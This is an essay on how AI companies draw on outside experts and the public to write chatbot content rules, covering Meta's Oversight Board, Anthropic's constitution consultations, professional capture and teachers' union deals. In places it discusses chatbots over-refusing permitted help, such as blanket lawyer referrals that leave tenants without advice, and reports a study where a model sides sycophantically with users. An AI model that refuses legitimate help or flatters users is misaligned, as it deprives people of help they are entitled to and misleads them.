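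The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists 43 policy recommendations, of which six were complete, 34 were in progress and three were long-term. The list seems to leave out work that Meta finished in earlier years, so it is a better measure of the backlog than of the Board's overall success.

The Oversight Board asks Meta for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented, and it uses a separate label when Meta reports progress but publishes nothing to demonstrate it. In one assessment, the Board gave that label to its recommendation from the breast cancer case that Meta regularly audit a sample of automated removals and learn from its mistakes. Meta may have been running excellent audits, but outsiders could not confirm it.

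Some recommendations state in advance what would count as success. For example, the Oversight Board told Meta to let moderators see every image in a post before judging it, and said it would consider this done when Meta shared internal documents showing the new interface. A medical association could similarly ask an AI company to publish a pass rate on 200 agreed questions about overdoses, rather than just asking for "better" answers.

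The Board's advice has also led to measurable results. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) credits it with clearer notices for people whose posts Meta removes after a government complaint. Over a year, Meta's user notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Turner was writing for Meta, which relies mainly on internal data for such assessments, although the Board does some of its own.

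Critics want to know whether the platforms are better overall. Dawn reported that Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights said moderation on Meta's platforms had "rather gotten worse" since the Board began. The Board itself has admitted to frustrations. A company can follow most of an adviser's recommendations and still make one large decision, such as the January 2025 overhaul, that matters more than all of them.

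### A legal duty to answer

American government agencies face a stricter version of the fifth test. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed binding rule, invite written comments and explain its final decision. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments. Courts generally treat a comment as significant when it raises a relevant point that, if correct, could require a change to the rule, so an agency may need to give only one answer to a thousand identical letters.

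Courts can enforce an agency's duty to respond to public comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused enforcement of a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one objection. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

An agency can reject every comment it receives, provided it explains why, but if it leaves comments unanswered, a court may suspend the rule. Meta similarly promises to answer the Oversight Board within 60 days, but no court will suspend a content rule because Meta's reply was evasive.

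The procedure also has drawbacks that would affect AI companies more than most agencies. Rules can take years, and officials often settle the main questions before they publish a proposal. A company that discovers its chatbot is encouraging suicide should change the system instructions that day. It could then invite comments on the emergency change and revise it later, as agencies sometimes do when they have good cause to act immediately.

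### Outside feedback on Claude's constitution

The clearest published evidence that outside input changed Anthropic's constitution for Claude involves the general public, not a profession. In the 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model and could submit their own. Anthropic used the results to train an experimental model. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on being accessible and accommodating to people with disabilities, to Claude's constitution.

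That passes the sixth test, because Anthropic named both the source and the new principle. But Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to use. Suresh and colleagues point out that its developers kept principles with broad agreement and dropped controversial ones, such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first. They also object that participants had no guarantee their input would affect the model and couldn't clearly see how it did.

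In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts while writing the document and expected to keep consulting people in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The acknowledgements name about 15 outside reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen.

Publishing the names is an advantage over Meta's practice because a journalist can ask the reviewers what they said. But Anthropic did not publish their comments with the constitution or credit any passage to one of them, so readers can't tell whether a reviewer rewrote a section or simply approved it. Readers also can't learn much about affected professions from a list of fields. A legal philosopher and a lawyer who defends tenants would probably give very different advice on what Claude should tell someone facing eviction.

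Comparing Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 constitutions is little help in telling whether a consultation changed anything. The first was a list of short principles and the second is continuous prose, so almost every sentence is new. Comparisons will become more useful as Anthropic revises the 2026 text, especially if it publishes reviewers' comments with each revision.

### What a change or a refusal proves

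A rule that changes after a consultation may have changed for other reasons. Meta's *How we update the Community Standards* lists triggers for a revision, including the company's own research, questions from enforcement staff, outside complaints and press coverage. These often occur at the same time.

The Oversight Board recommended in February 2024 that Meta label manipulated media. Meta announced broader labels that April, and the Board counts this among its successes. But the day after the Board published its decision, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images using standards it was developing with other companies, so it must have been working on this already. The Board probably influenced how far the labels went, but Meta would almost certainly have introduced some kind of label without it.

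Companies can also choose advisers who already agree with them, or ask only about changes they already want to make. The consultation then looks successful because every recommendation appears in the final text. Evidence of influence would be more persuasive if a company changed a policy it had publicly defended, even though the change went against its interests, and said whose argument had convinced it.

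A refusal is just as ambiguous. In May 2026 Meta rejected the Board's proposal for a separate rulebook on AI-generated content, but on the same day it partly accepted recommendations on visible content credentials, better detection tools and invisible watermarks. Because Meta agreed to some of the substance, its response is hard to describe as tokenism. Advisers can also be wrong, and when they contradict one another, the company has to reject some of their advice.

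Some influence leaves no trace in a policy's text. At a 2024 session on content moderation, the academic Jeffrey Howard argued that scholars should offer platforms frameworks and insights instead of pushing particular policies, according to Digital Watch's *WS #164 Strengthening content moderation through expert input*. Staff who absorb such ideas may write better rules for years without remembering where they came from. Birhane and colleagues warn that the benefits of participation can be gradual and hard to measure.

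A company could measure part of the effect with a simple experiment. It could randomly pick 20 of 40 draft rules on mental health for clinicians to review, and have its own staff revise all 40. Other clinicians would then judge replies from models following each set, without knowing which rules had gone to outside review. If the reviewed rules produced clearly better replies, that would be good evidence that the consultation helped. If not, the company would know it needed different advisers, better questions or more willingness to act on the answers.

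## Can a company or a profession bend the process to its own interest?

Both can, although there is little direct proof that either has done so with AI content rules. Companies choose, pay and brief most of the experts they consult. Professions have a long record of supporting rules that protect both their clients and their incomes, and a rule against chatbots acting like therapists or lawyers could do the same.

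### What capture means

The standard theory of capture comes from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the American economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it to their own benefit. An industry may want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitutes for its product, or help keeping prices up. It often succeeds because each firm stands to gain a lot, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Stigler's examples included occupations that ask the state to license them.

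Later scholars have asked for better evidence of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve the term for cases where an industry has intentionally and repeatedly steered regulation away from the public interest. A rule that benefits an industry doesn't prove capture, because the public may benefit too. In the same book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see things as the industry does because they share its background, admire its people or meet them often.

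AI companies write their own content rules, so they have no regulator to capture. Loosening a rule to attract customers is an ordinary business decision. The idea of capture is useful when a company says a rule serves users and cites experts' approval as evidence, because the company may have influenced those experts.

Stigler's theory applies more directly to professions. A chatbot can replace some of what lawyers and therapists sell, so Stigler would have expected both professions to want limits on it. An AI company has a commercial reason to resist those limits, because customers dislike a chatbot that refuses to help. But a company worried about lawsuits may also want its chatbot to say less. Users are most at risk when the company and the profession want the same restriction for their own reasons, as they might for advice that normally requires a license.

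### How a company can influence its advisers

The simplest way for a company to bend the process is to choose the questions, which also reduces its need to pick sympathetic experts. OpenAI or one of its collaborators set the agenda for every session of the company's 2024 workshops with clinicians, according to Feng and colleagues. The clinicians could argue freely about categories and rules, but neither task required them to consider whether a general chatbot should counsel distressed people at all.

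The effect of payment is harder to judge. The best evidence comes from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Nobody has made a similar comparison for advice on AI content rules.

Confidentiality and access can have the same effect without any money. OpenAI, for example, controlled what Sora's early testers could share. A researcher who depends on a company for user data or early access to models knows that the company can withdraw either.

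Journalists now have a similar conflict of interest. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google, while Anthropic has given nothing. Tofel, a former ProPublica executive, thinks newsrooms need the money and doesn't object to how they are using it, but urges caution. Newsrooms report on OpenAI, and some news organisations are suing it over copyright.

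### A coalition that left out its funder

The clearest recent case of a company using other people's credibility is a dispute over child safety in California, though it concerned a proposed state law rather than a company's own rules. In late 2025, OpenAI and the non-profit Common Sense Media were promoting rival ballot measures on children's use of AI. In January 2026 they agreed on a joint measure, which Common Sense Media (2026) said would require companies to estimate users' ages and prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency.

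The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations for support. Its emails and website did not mention OpenAI, its only funder, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. One non-profit leader told the Standard that learning about the funding gave them "a very grimy feeling".

OpenAI had disclosed its role in a January filing with the state, which describes the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2026), but the organisations receiving the emails would have had to look for that filing.

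Other groups objected to the measure itself. In March, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue and let companies write their own rules. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor to support a different bill on companion chatbots, this time in its own name, so readers knew whose interests the letter represented.

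Common Sense Media published its critical tests of ChatGPT's teenage version in October despite its partnership with OpenAI. It had entered the partnership openly and with a rival measure of its own, so it had more bargaining power than the groups the coalition emailed.

### The teachers' academy

In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide $23 million over five years to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the country. The AFT's New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, hosts the academy at its headquarters.

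Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year, according to Campus Labor's *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical account written for union members. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) says the company's share is $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help and computing. Teachers and course developers also get priority access to OpenAI's education tools, credits for building their own, and help connecting AI to schools' learning systems.

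Critics think the companies are buying customers. The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) quotes the education writer Audrey Watters, who called the academy less a school than "a storefront". Matt Miller, a teacher who has written about AI, said training from AI companies tends to lead back to their products. Campus Labor objects that the union has not published its contracts with the companies and could have paid for the training itself.

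The figures support that last point. The companies' money averages $4.6 million a year, about 2% of the $220 million the union collected in dues in 2023–24. But the union could also leave the project fairly easily because the money is so small relative to its dues, which makes financial dependence less likely.

The AFT defends the academy by arguing that teachers need training and should control it. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, compared the academy to the centres where building unions train carpenters and electricians. Its research director, Rob Weil, told The 74 that companies could take part only if they accepted teaching that did not favour particular tools. In an email to supporters on launch day, the union also pointed to the Trump administration's hostility to public education.

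By May 2026, Weingarten was saying that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*). She had negotiated the partnership, so her statement is not independent evidence. A researcher could check it by comparing how often lessons use the funders' products and Google's, since Google is widely used in schools but did not fund the academy.

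The union's later behaviour is better evidence, and it shows that the funders had not bought the union's silence. At the same event, Weingarten called for bans on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots for under-16s, and for a tax on large technology companies. The plan also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, although the union was running an academy that developers paid for. Delegates adopted the plan in July, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026).

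The plan threatened one part of their business less, because it left teachers free to use AI. A ban on digital tutors also protects teachers from a possible substitute. The educational case for the ban may still be sound, since young children may learn less if they rely on AI to think for them.

The union then went beyond giving advice and, in September, signed a binding agreement with Microsoft on AI in schools. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes it as the first with a major AI developer. Anthropic signed in November. Weingarten said in September that talks with OpenAI were continuing. The AFT (2026) described months of "intense negotiations" with Microsoft. The companies had been slow to sign because they would have to change their products.

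Most of the agreement concerns data. It bars companies from training models on what pupils and teachers enter, with a narrow exception for safety. It also includes at least one rule on chatbot behaviour, a ban on AI "companions" for students.

The signed text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), is narrower than the announcements suggest. It covers products designed mainly for education and excludes general-purpose ones, so it would not cover a pupil's use of an ordinary chatbot at home. It lasts two years unless both sides renew it. Its principles apply to customers who have "opted in", whereas NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), drawing on the union's announcement, reports that they apply automatically to school districts already using Claude for Teachers. Anthropic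 may have opted those districts in, but they should ask for written confirmation.

Enforcement also depends partly on an academy that the companies fund. The academy awards the standard as a "seal of excellence" and can remove a company that breaks it and doesn't fix the problem. If Microsoft broke the standard, the academy would have to discipline its own largest donor. This is a serious conflict of interest, but the evidence so far does not show that the companies have captured the academy.

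### What occupational licensing shows

Research on occupational licensing is the best guide to how professions behave when they help write the rules for their own work. A licence keeps out competitors as well as incompetent practitioners. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones, though later estimates are often lower.

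Some restrictions raise prices without any visible gain in safety. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that when states let nurse practitioners work more independently of doctors, the price of a routine child health check fell by 3 to 16%. They found no measurable change in infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

Other restrictions save lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%. Untrained midwives were dangerous, and the licences required relevant skills. A profession's financial interest in a rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule works.

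A case about teeth whitening shows how a profession can act from a selfish motive. North Carolina's dental board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop offering the service. Most of the board's members were practising dentists, and many had earned substantial fees from whitening. In a 2015 ruling against the board, the Supreme Court noted that few of the dentists' complaints mentioned harm to customers, while most were about the low prices their new competitors charged.

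### Rules against acting like a therapist or lawyer

Experts who write rules for chatbots are in a similar position to the dental board, though without its legal powers. Many experts in the PolicyPad trial did not want a model to play their own role. Feng and colleagues argue that drafting such rules gives experts a voice over their displacement by AI. Experts should be included because people whose work is at risk deserve a hearing, but they should also declare their interest, since users may assume that they are thinking only of clients.

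There are good safety reasons for these rules too. A chatbot that sounds like a lawyer may lead someone to confess to a crime in a conversation that a court can obtain. A lonely person may trust a chatbot "therapist" that cannot call an ambulance or notice that they have stopped eating. Cheong and colleagues report that the lawyers in the 2023 workshops also wanted a chatbot not to pretend to be human.

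Whether a rule favours a profession over users depends largely on how much it prohibits. A rule against a chatbot claiming to hold a licence prevents a harmful deception and deprives users of almost nothing. If the rule also stops the chatbot from explaining an eviction notice, the profession may gain more from it and users may lose useful help.

Suppose 1,000 tenants facing eviction ask a chatbot for advice, and only 150 of them could get a lawyer. The chatbot is right 95% of the time and, for simplicity, the lawyers are always right. If a rule makes the chatbot refer everyone to a lawyer, 150 people get good advice and 850 get none. The rule does more good than harm only if a wrong answer hurts a tenant more than 16 times as much as a right answer helps. At 80% accuracy, the threshold would fall to about three times. So a rule that is sensible for a weak model may become harmful as the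 model improves.

Researchers could look for several signs of which motive is stronger.

| Evidence | Suggests concern for clients | Suggests concern for income |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks with equal risk, only one of which lawyers usually charge for | Experts want the same limits on both | Experts want stricter limits on the paid task |
| Views of salaried legal aid lawyers and lawyers who charge fees | The two groups broadly agree | Those who charge fees want stricter limits |
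| Models make fewer mistakes | Experts relax the rule | Experts defend the same rule with new reasons |
| Complaints that led to the rule | They describe harm to clients | They describe lost business or low prices |

The first comparison would make a good experiment, because researchers could choose the tasks and ask other experts to rate the risks in advance. None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A legal aid lawyer might want looser limits after seeing many people go without help, and a lawyer who charges fees might want stricter ones after repairing the damage from bad advice.

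The 2023 workshops provide a little evidence against the financial explanation. One attorney told Cheong and colleagues that chatbots could give more detailed advice to sophisticated users, such as corporate clients, who were less likely to misunderstand it. Corporate clients are also among the best-paying, so a lawyer thinking mainly about fees would probably have suggested giving them less detailed advice than other users.

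### Who speaks for the profession?

Even when a profession wins a say, its established members may be the only ones who use it. In the case of the teachers' academy, Weingarten signed the agreement with OpenAI on 10 June 2025 and the union announced the academy on 8 July, but the union's executive council did not adopt the resolution endorsing it until 22 July. That resolution, AFT's *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, promised educators "robust representation" on the academy's decision-making bodies. The council may have discussed the plan earlier, but Campus Labor points out that the council's minutes are not public.

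Members of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) had forced the union to give up a funder before. The AFT took more than $7 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then ended the arrangement because many teachers distrusted the foundation's ideas on school reform. But teachers who belong to no union, or to the larger National Education Association, have no vote in the AFT.

Companies and researchers can further narrow who represents a profession through their choice of experts. Feng and colleagues required experts to have worked with clients for at least two years and to have completed or be pursuing an advanced degree. They acknowledge that "expertise" is contested and call their definition narrow. It would exclude many crisis-line volunteers and paralegals, who often help people before a psychologist or attorney does. Cheong and colleagues recruited through mailing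 lists and personal networks, which favour people with the right contacts.

Experts abroad are even easier to overlook. Of the 20 legal experts in the 2023 workshops, 18 were based in the United States, one in Britain and one in Mexico. Unlicensed people may not give legal advice in the United States, but in England and Wales anyone may give general legal advice, and only authorised people may carry out certain activities, such as conducting litigation. If a company applied the American lawyers' preferences worldwide, English tenants would lose help from its AI that a neighbour could lawfully give them.

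### Remedies

**Disclosing interests** is easy and necessary but does not remove the conflict. The California coalition shows that a public filing is little use if the people whose support a company wants never see it. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain and colleagues had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A company should therefore also avoid giving the deciding vote on a rule to experts with a direct stake in it.

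Letting outside bodies choose the experts would stop a company from picking people who favour it, but a bar association may send its own leaders. A random draw from the public register of licensed practitioners would reach more freelancers and dissenters, and the organisers could add places for unlicensed workers and people from other countries. Experts who lose a vote should be able to publish a minority opinion, so that readers can see when a profession is divided.

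Client representatives can point out how a rule hurts the people it is meant to protect. A tenant who has faced eviction without a lawyer would probably notice the harm in a "see a lawyer" rule sooner than an attorney would. But one representative is easy to outvote. North Carolina's dental board, for example, had six dentists, one hygienist and one consumer. Clients need enough seats to affect the result, and they need to be paid enough that poorer people can attend.

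Rotating members makes it harder for them to grow comfortable with the company, but it also removes experienced people. Staggered terms would keep some experienced members in place, and a ban on renewal would stop the company from rewarding agreeable members with another term.

Independent payment has the best experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors check their readings. Their 2013 paper reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to record an illegal pollution level as legal, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. Clinical judgement is also harder to check than a pollution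 reading.

AI companies could adopt much of this by paying into a common fund run by an outside body, which would choose the experts, set their fees and decide who works on the next rule. OpenAI has accepted part of the idea for research. In November 2026, it committed $2 million to an international research network whose scientists control their own conclusions and will publish negative results (*Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*). OpenAI can still decide whether to give more, so researchers who want a second grant may be cautious. They would have less reason to be cautious if the fund had several contributors and commitments lasting many years.

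## Should professionals have more say than the public?

Professionals should usually settle questions of fact in an AI content rule, such as which symptoms need urgent treatment. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk, cost or worry other people should accept. Paying experts from an independent fund would make their advice more trustworthy but would not give them authority over patients' priorities.

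### Knowing more and being affected

People can claim a say in a rule because they know more about its subject or because they have to live with it. A cardiologist knows which chest pains are dangerous, while a patient knows what it is like to lose a day's pay for an appointment that finds nothing serious. Some claims rest almost entirely on being affected, such as Bryan Cranston's objection to a copy of his face, which required no expertise in AI.

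In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) show how the two grounds can diverge. They asked four chatbots about partners who use phones, trackers or shared accounts to control someone. Expert reviewers judged 81% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective. One model recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic, to people worried about spyware on their phones.

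The researchers also asked 114 survivors of such abuse whether they could act on the advice. Some found it overwhelmingly long or too expensive to follow, and some worried that it ignored the danger of provoking the abuser. The chatbots used older models, so current ones may make fewer mistakes. But survivors and security experts could not have replaced each other in this study, since a survivor may not know that a VPN won't remove spyware, and an expert may not know that the abuser checks the phone bill.

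### The case for each

The main argument for giving professionals priority is that a mistaken rule can injure people even if most of the public supports it. Most back pain gets better without treatment. But back pain with numbness between the legs or new difficulty urinating can mean pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, and the person may need surgery within a day or two. Few members of the public would think to include these symptoms in a rule about back pain.

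Clinicians also have a duty of care, a legal and ethical obligation to look after the people they treat, and can lose their licences if they neglect it. Survey participants face no penalty for bad advice. This is a weaker reason to give clinicians more say over AI rules than over ordinary medicine, because ChatGPT's users are not patients of the doctors who advise OpenAI. A medical regulator is also unlikely to discipline a doctor over a rule that a company wrote.

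The public's case for having a say rests partly on legitimacy. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes the principle that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. Doctors picked by a company can't claim to represent its users.

The public's other argument is that expertise can't settle choices between values. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about back pain, and 20 of them have a serious condition. A cautious rule sends 2,000 people to a doctor and catches 19 of the 20. A looser rule sends 300 and catches 16. Doctors can estimate these figures far better than the public. But the cautious rule takes 1,700 more appointments to catch three more cases, or about 570 per case, and medical training doesn't show whether that is worth it. That depends on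 who pays, how much longer other patients wait, and how people feel about a small risk of serious harm.

### Experts and lay people judging the same answers

Lay people can miss things that experts notice, even when asked to look for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. When answering as a friend, it was more likely to endorse the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame, and less likely to suggest another way of seeing it. When answering as a therapist, it did the reverse.

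Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults then judged samples of these replies. The experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of lay raters noticed only 18. Lay raters also found the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A company that relied on users' ratings could easily overlook a chatbot that tends to take the side of whoever is complaining.

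The experts had trouble with endorsement too. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.40, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone whose employer has cheated them may deserve to hear that they are right. The clinicians' training seems to have helped them spot the behaviour, but the study doesn't show that they would be better at deciding when it is appropriate.

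Doctors also seem more discriminating about medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and how urgently it told people to act, while the lay raters thought all three chatbots were about equally good. Lay raters tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

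That comparison is not fully direct, because only the physicians rated accuracy and urgency, and only the lay people rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its score for completeness.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compared answers about inflammatory bowel disease from ChatGPT and from doctors. Patients and physicians both rated the answers for accuracy and empathy. Physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's slightly higher. Patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic, but physicians saw no difference. The physicians are probably the better judges of accuracy, and the patients of empathy.

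Mistaking an appealing answer for an accurate one can be dangerous. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, reports that replies rated more empathetic sometimes matched the scientific consensus less well and had more potential for harm. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants rated even inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

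Patients do notice some differences in quality. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated chatbot and physician replies to people with cancer. For messages seeking general education, the panel rated both similarly for trustworthiness. For those about medical decisions, 49% of the chatbot's ratings were "not" or only "slightly" trustworthy, compared with 7% of the physicians'. Experts and lay people can also agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both preferred AI answers to those of human therapists.

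### What happened when companies asked the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic project, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI should follow. They recruited participants to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements about how an AI should behave and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that the training method couldn't fulfil, 275 statements remained.

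Software then split participants into two groups by how similarly they voted. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other, and it needed about 0.72 to get into the constitution. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.57 and be left out, even if the first group were twice as large and 83% of all participants therefore agreed.

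*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the project still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but not a small group whose members are spread across both sides. If ten of the participants were nurses, all ten could object to a principle and barely change its score.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It did about as well on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They also found a small difference in harmlessness, but the paper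 labels that score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

These results suggest that a company can use rules from the public without making its model less capable. They don't show that the model followed those rules, because the researchers did not measure this directly. The project also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. This is a serious gap for medical advice, where being careful often conflicts with not alarming people.

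In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged replies instead of writing rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

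OpenAI's researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which the company then reviewed internally. The AI consultancy OwnYourAI summarised the outcomes in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its topic | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Rejected | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
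| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Need for more research and safeguards |

Erotica is the clearest case of experts and the public disagreeing about a real rule. A large share of participants supported allowing it, but OpenAI's Expert Council later reportedly opposed the company's plan. Neither view was a sound basis for a decision. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had not weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance, and the council had no known specialist in sexuality. OpenAI also never showed participants the final amendments, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood them.

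A follow-up in January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made participants' reasons easier to examine by publishing about 15,000 criteria, many written by the participants, for judging replies to 986 prompts. The researchers tested the criteria with 982 people, including 297 new recruits. These people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

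Some of the criteria require the model to refer users to professionals. In one prompt, a user wanted to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents. The criteria required the model to refuse and to recommend experts in Guatemalan adoption law. Lay people can recognise when someone needs a legal expert, even if they don't know the law themselves.

Meta's Community Forums gave people more opportunity to think before answering. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). The lab used Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample answers a survey, discusses the subject in small groups, and answers the survey again. A year later, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa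 took part in a forum on AI agents, according to Meta's *Community Forums*.

This method suits trade-offs better than a quick vote, because participants hear the other side before giving their final answer. Its effect on Meta's rules is harder to see. Meta says it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", but that is too vague for an outsider to trace the findings to a particular chatbot rule.

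### Dividing the work on one rule

In one workable arrangement, the public ranks a rule's aims, professionals draft the procedure, and the people the rule serves review the result. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a similar split between public will and expert intelligence. A rule on when a chatbot should urge someone with back pain to see a doctor, for example, could be written this way.

The company would first show a representative sample of the public estimates like the ones above and ask how many extra appointments they would accept to catch one more serious case. Asking whether safety matters would be pointless, since nearly everyone will say yes. Participants would need time to discuss the question, as in Meta's forums, and should hear from someone who was harmed by a late diagnosis and someone who can't afford a visit.

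Family doctors, emergency nurses and physiotherapists would then write a procedure to meet that target. They might have the model ask about numbness and bladder problems, send anyone with these symptoms to an emergency department immediately, and otherwise explain how to manage the pain and when to book an appointment. The professionals would have the final say on the warning signs. If the public's target proved unachievable, they would have to report that openly and not quietly substitute their own.

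Finally, people with back pain would try a model that follows the draft procedure. They might point out that many users won't mention bladder problems unless the model asks plainly, or that "see your doctor this week" is useless to someone who has to wait three weeks for an appointment. These reviewers could send the procedure back with reasons but could not delete a warning sign from it. Like other client representatives, they would need pay and enough seats to influence decisions.

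### Where the division breaks down

Aims and procedures are hard to separate. A doctor who writes "book an appointment if the pain lasts six weeks" has also decided how many late diagnoses to accept. The drafters could publish the expected results of waiting two, four and six weeks, then choose the wait that best meets the public's target. For many symptoms, though, nobody has good enough data to do this, so in practice the professionals will decide using their own judgement. They may also disagree, as the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did.

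A national sample can also overlook people with unusual needs. Someone with a rare disease may want the chatbot to take vague symptoms far more seriously than most people would want. Someone doctors have repeatedly dismissed may want help preparing for an appointment more than advice to make one. A false alarm also costs more in some countries, since a visit that is free in one may cost a week's wages in another. A single worldwide default would suit some of these people badly, whether professionals or the public wrote it.

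Patients can also miss problems when they review advice. They can tell whether it is clear and whether they can afford to follow it, but they may not notice that it leaves out a warning sign, and anyone who died because of such an omission can't take part in the review. The company would therefore need to track what happens to users after they get the advice.

The arrangement is least useful where professionals are themselves the people affected. Rules on copying an actor's face, for example, do not require a clinical procedure, and a public vote to allow copies would not mean the actor had consented.

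## How can professional knowledge be combined with abuse prevention?

A company can ask professionals what legitimate work looks like and what harm a refusal would do, ask abuse-prevention specialists how much harm a rule would allow, and test each draft against both legitimate and abusive requests. A rule on back pain needs little input from the specialists, because few people ask about back pain in order to hurt someone. Their input matters more for rules on hacking, dangerous viruses and children's safety, where a rule that allows everything honest professionals need may also allow the abuse it should prevent.

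### What each side sees

Penetration testers are security researchers whom clients pay to attack their systems. They often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real. Escape, a company that sells penetration testing, gives the example of a faulty permission check. Testers also know the consequences of an AI model's refusal, while the AI company's logs record only the refusal itself. One tester may lose ten minutes rewording a request, while another may leave a client's flaw open for a month.

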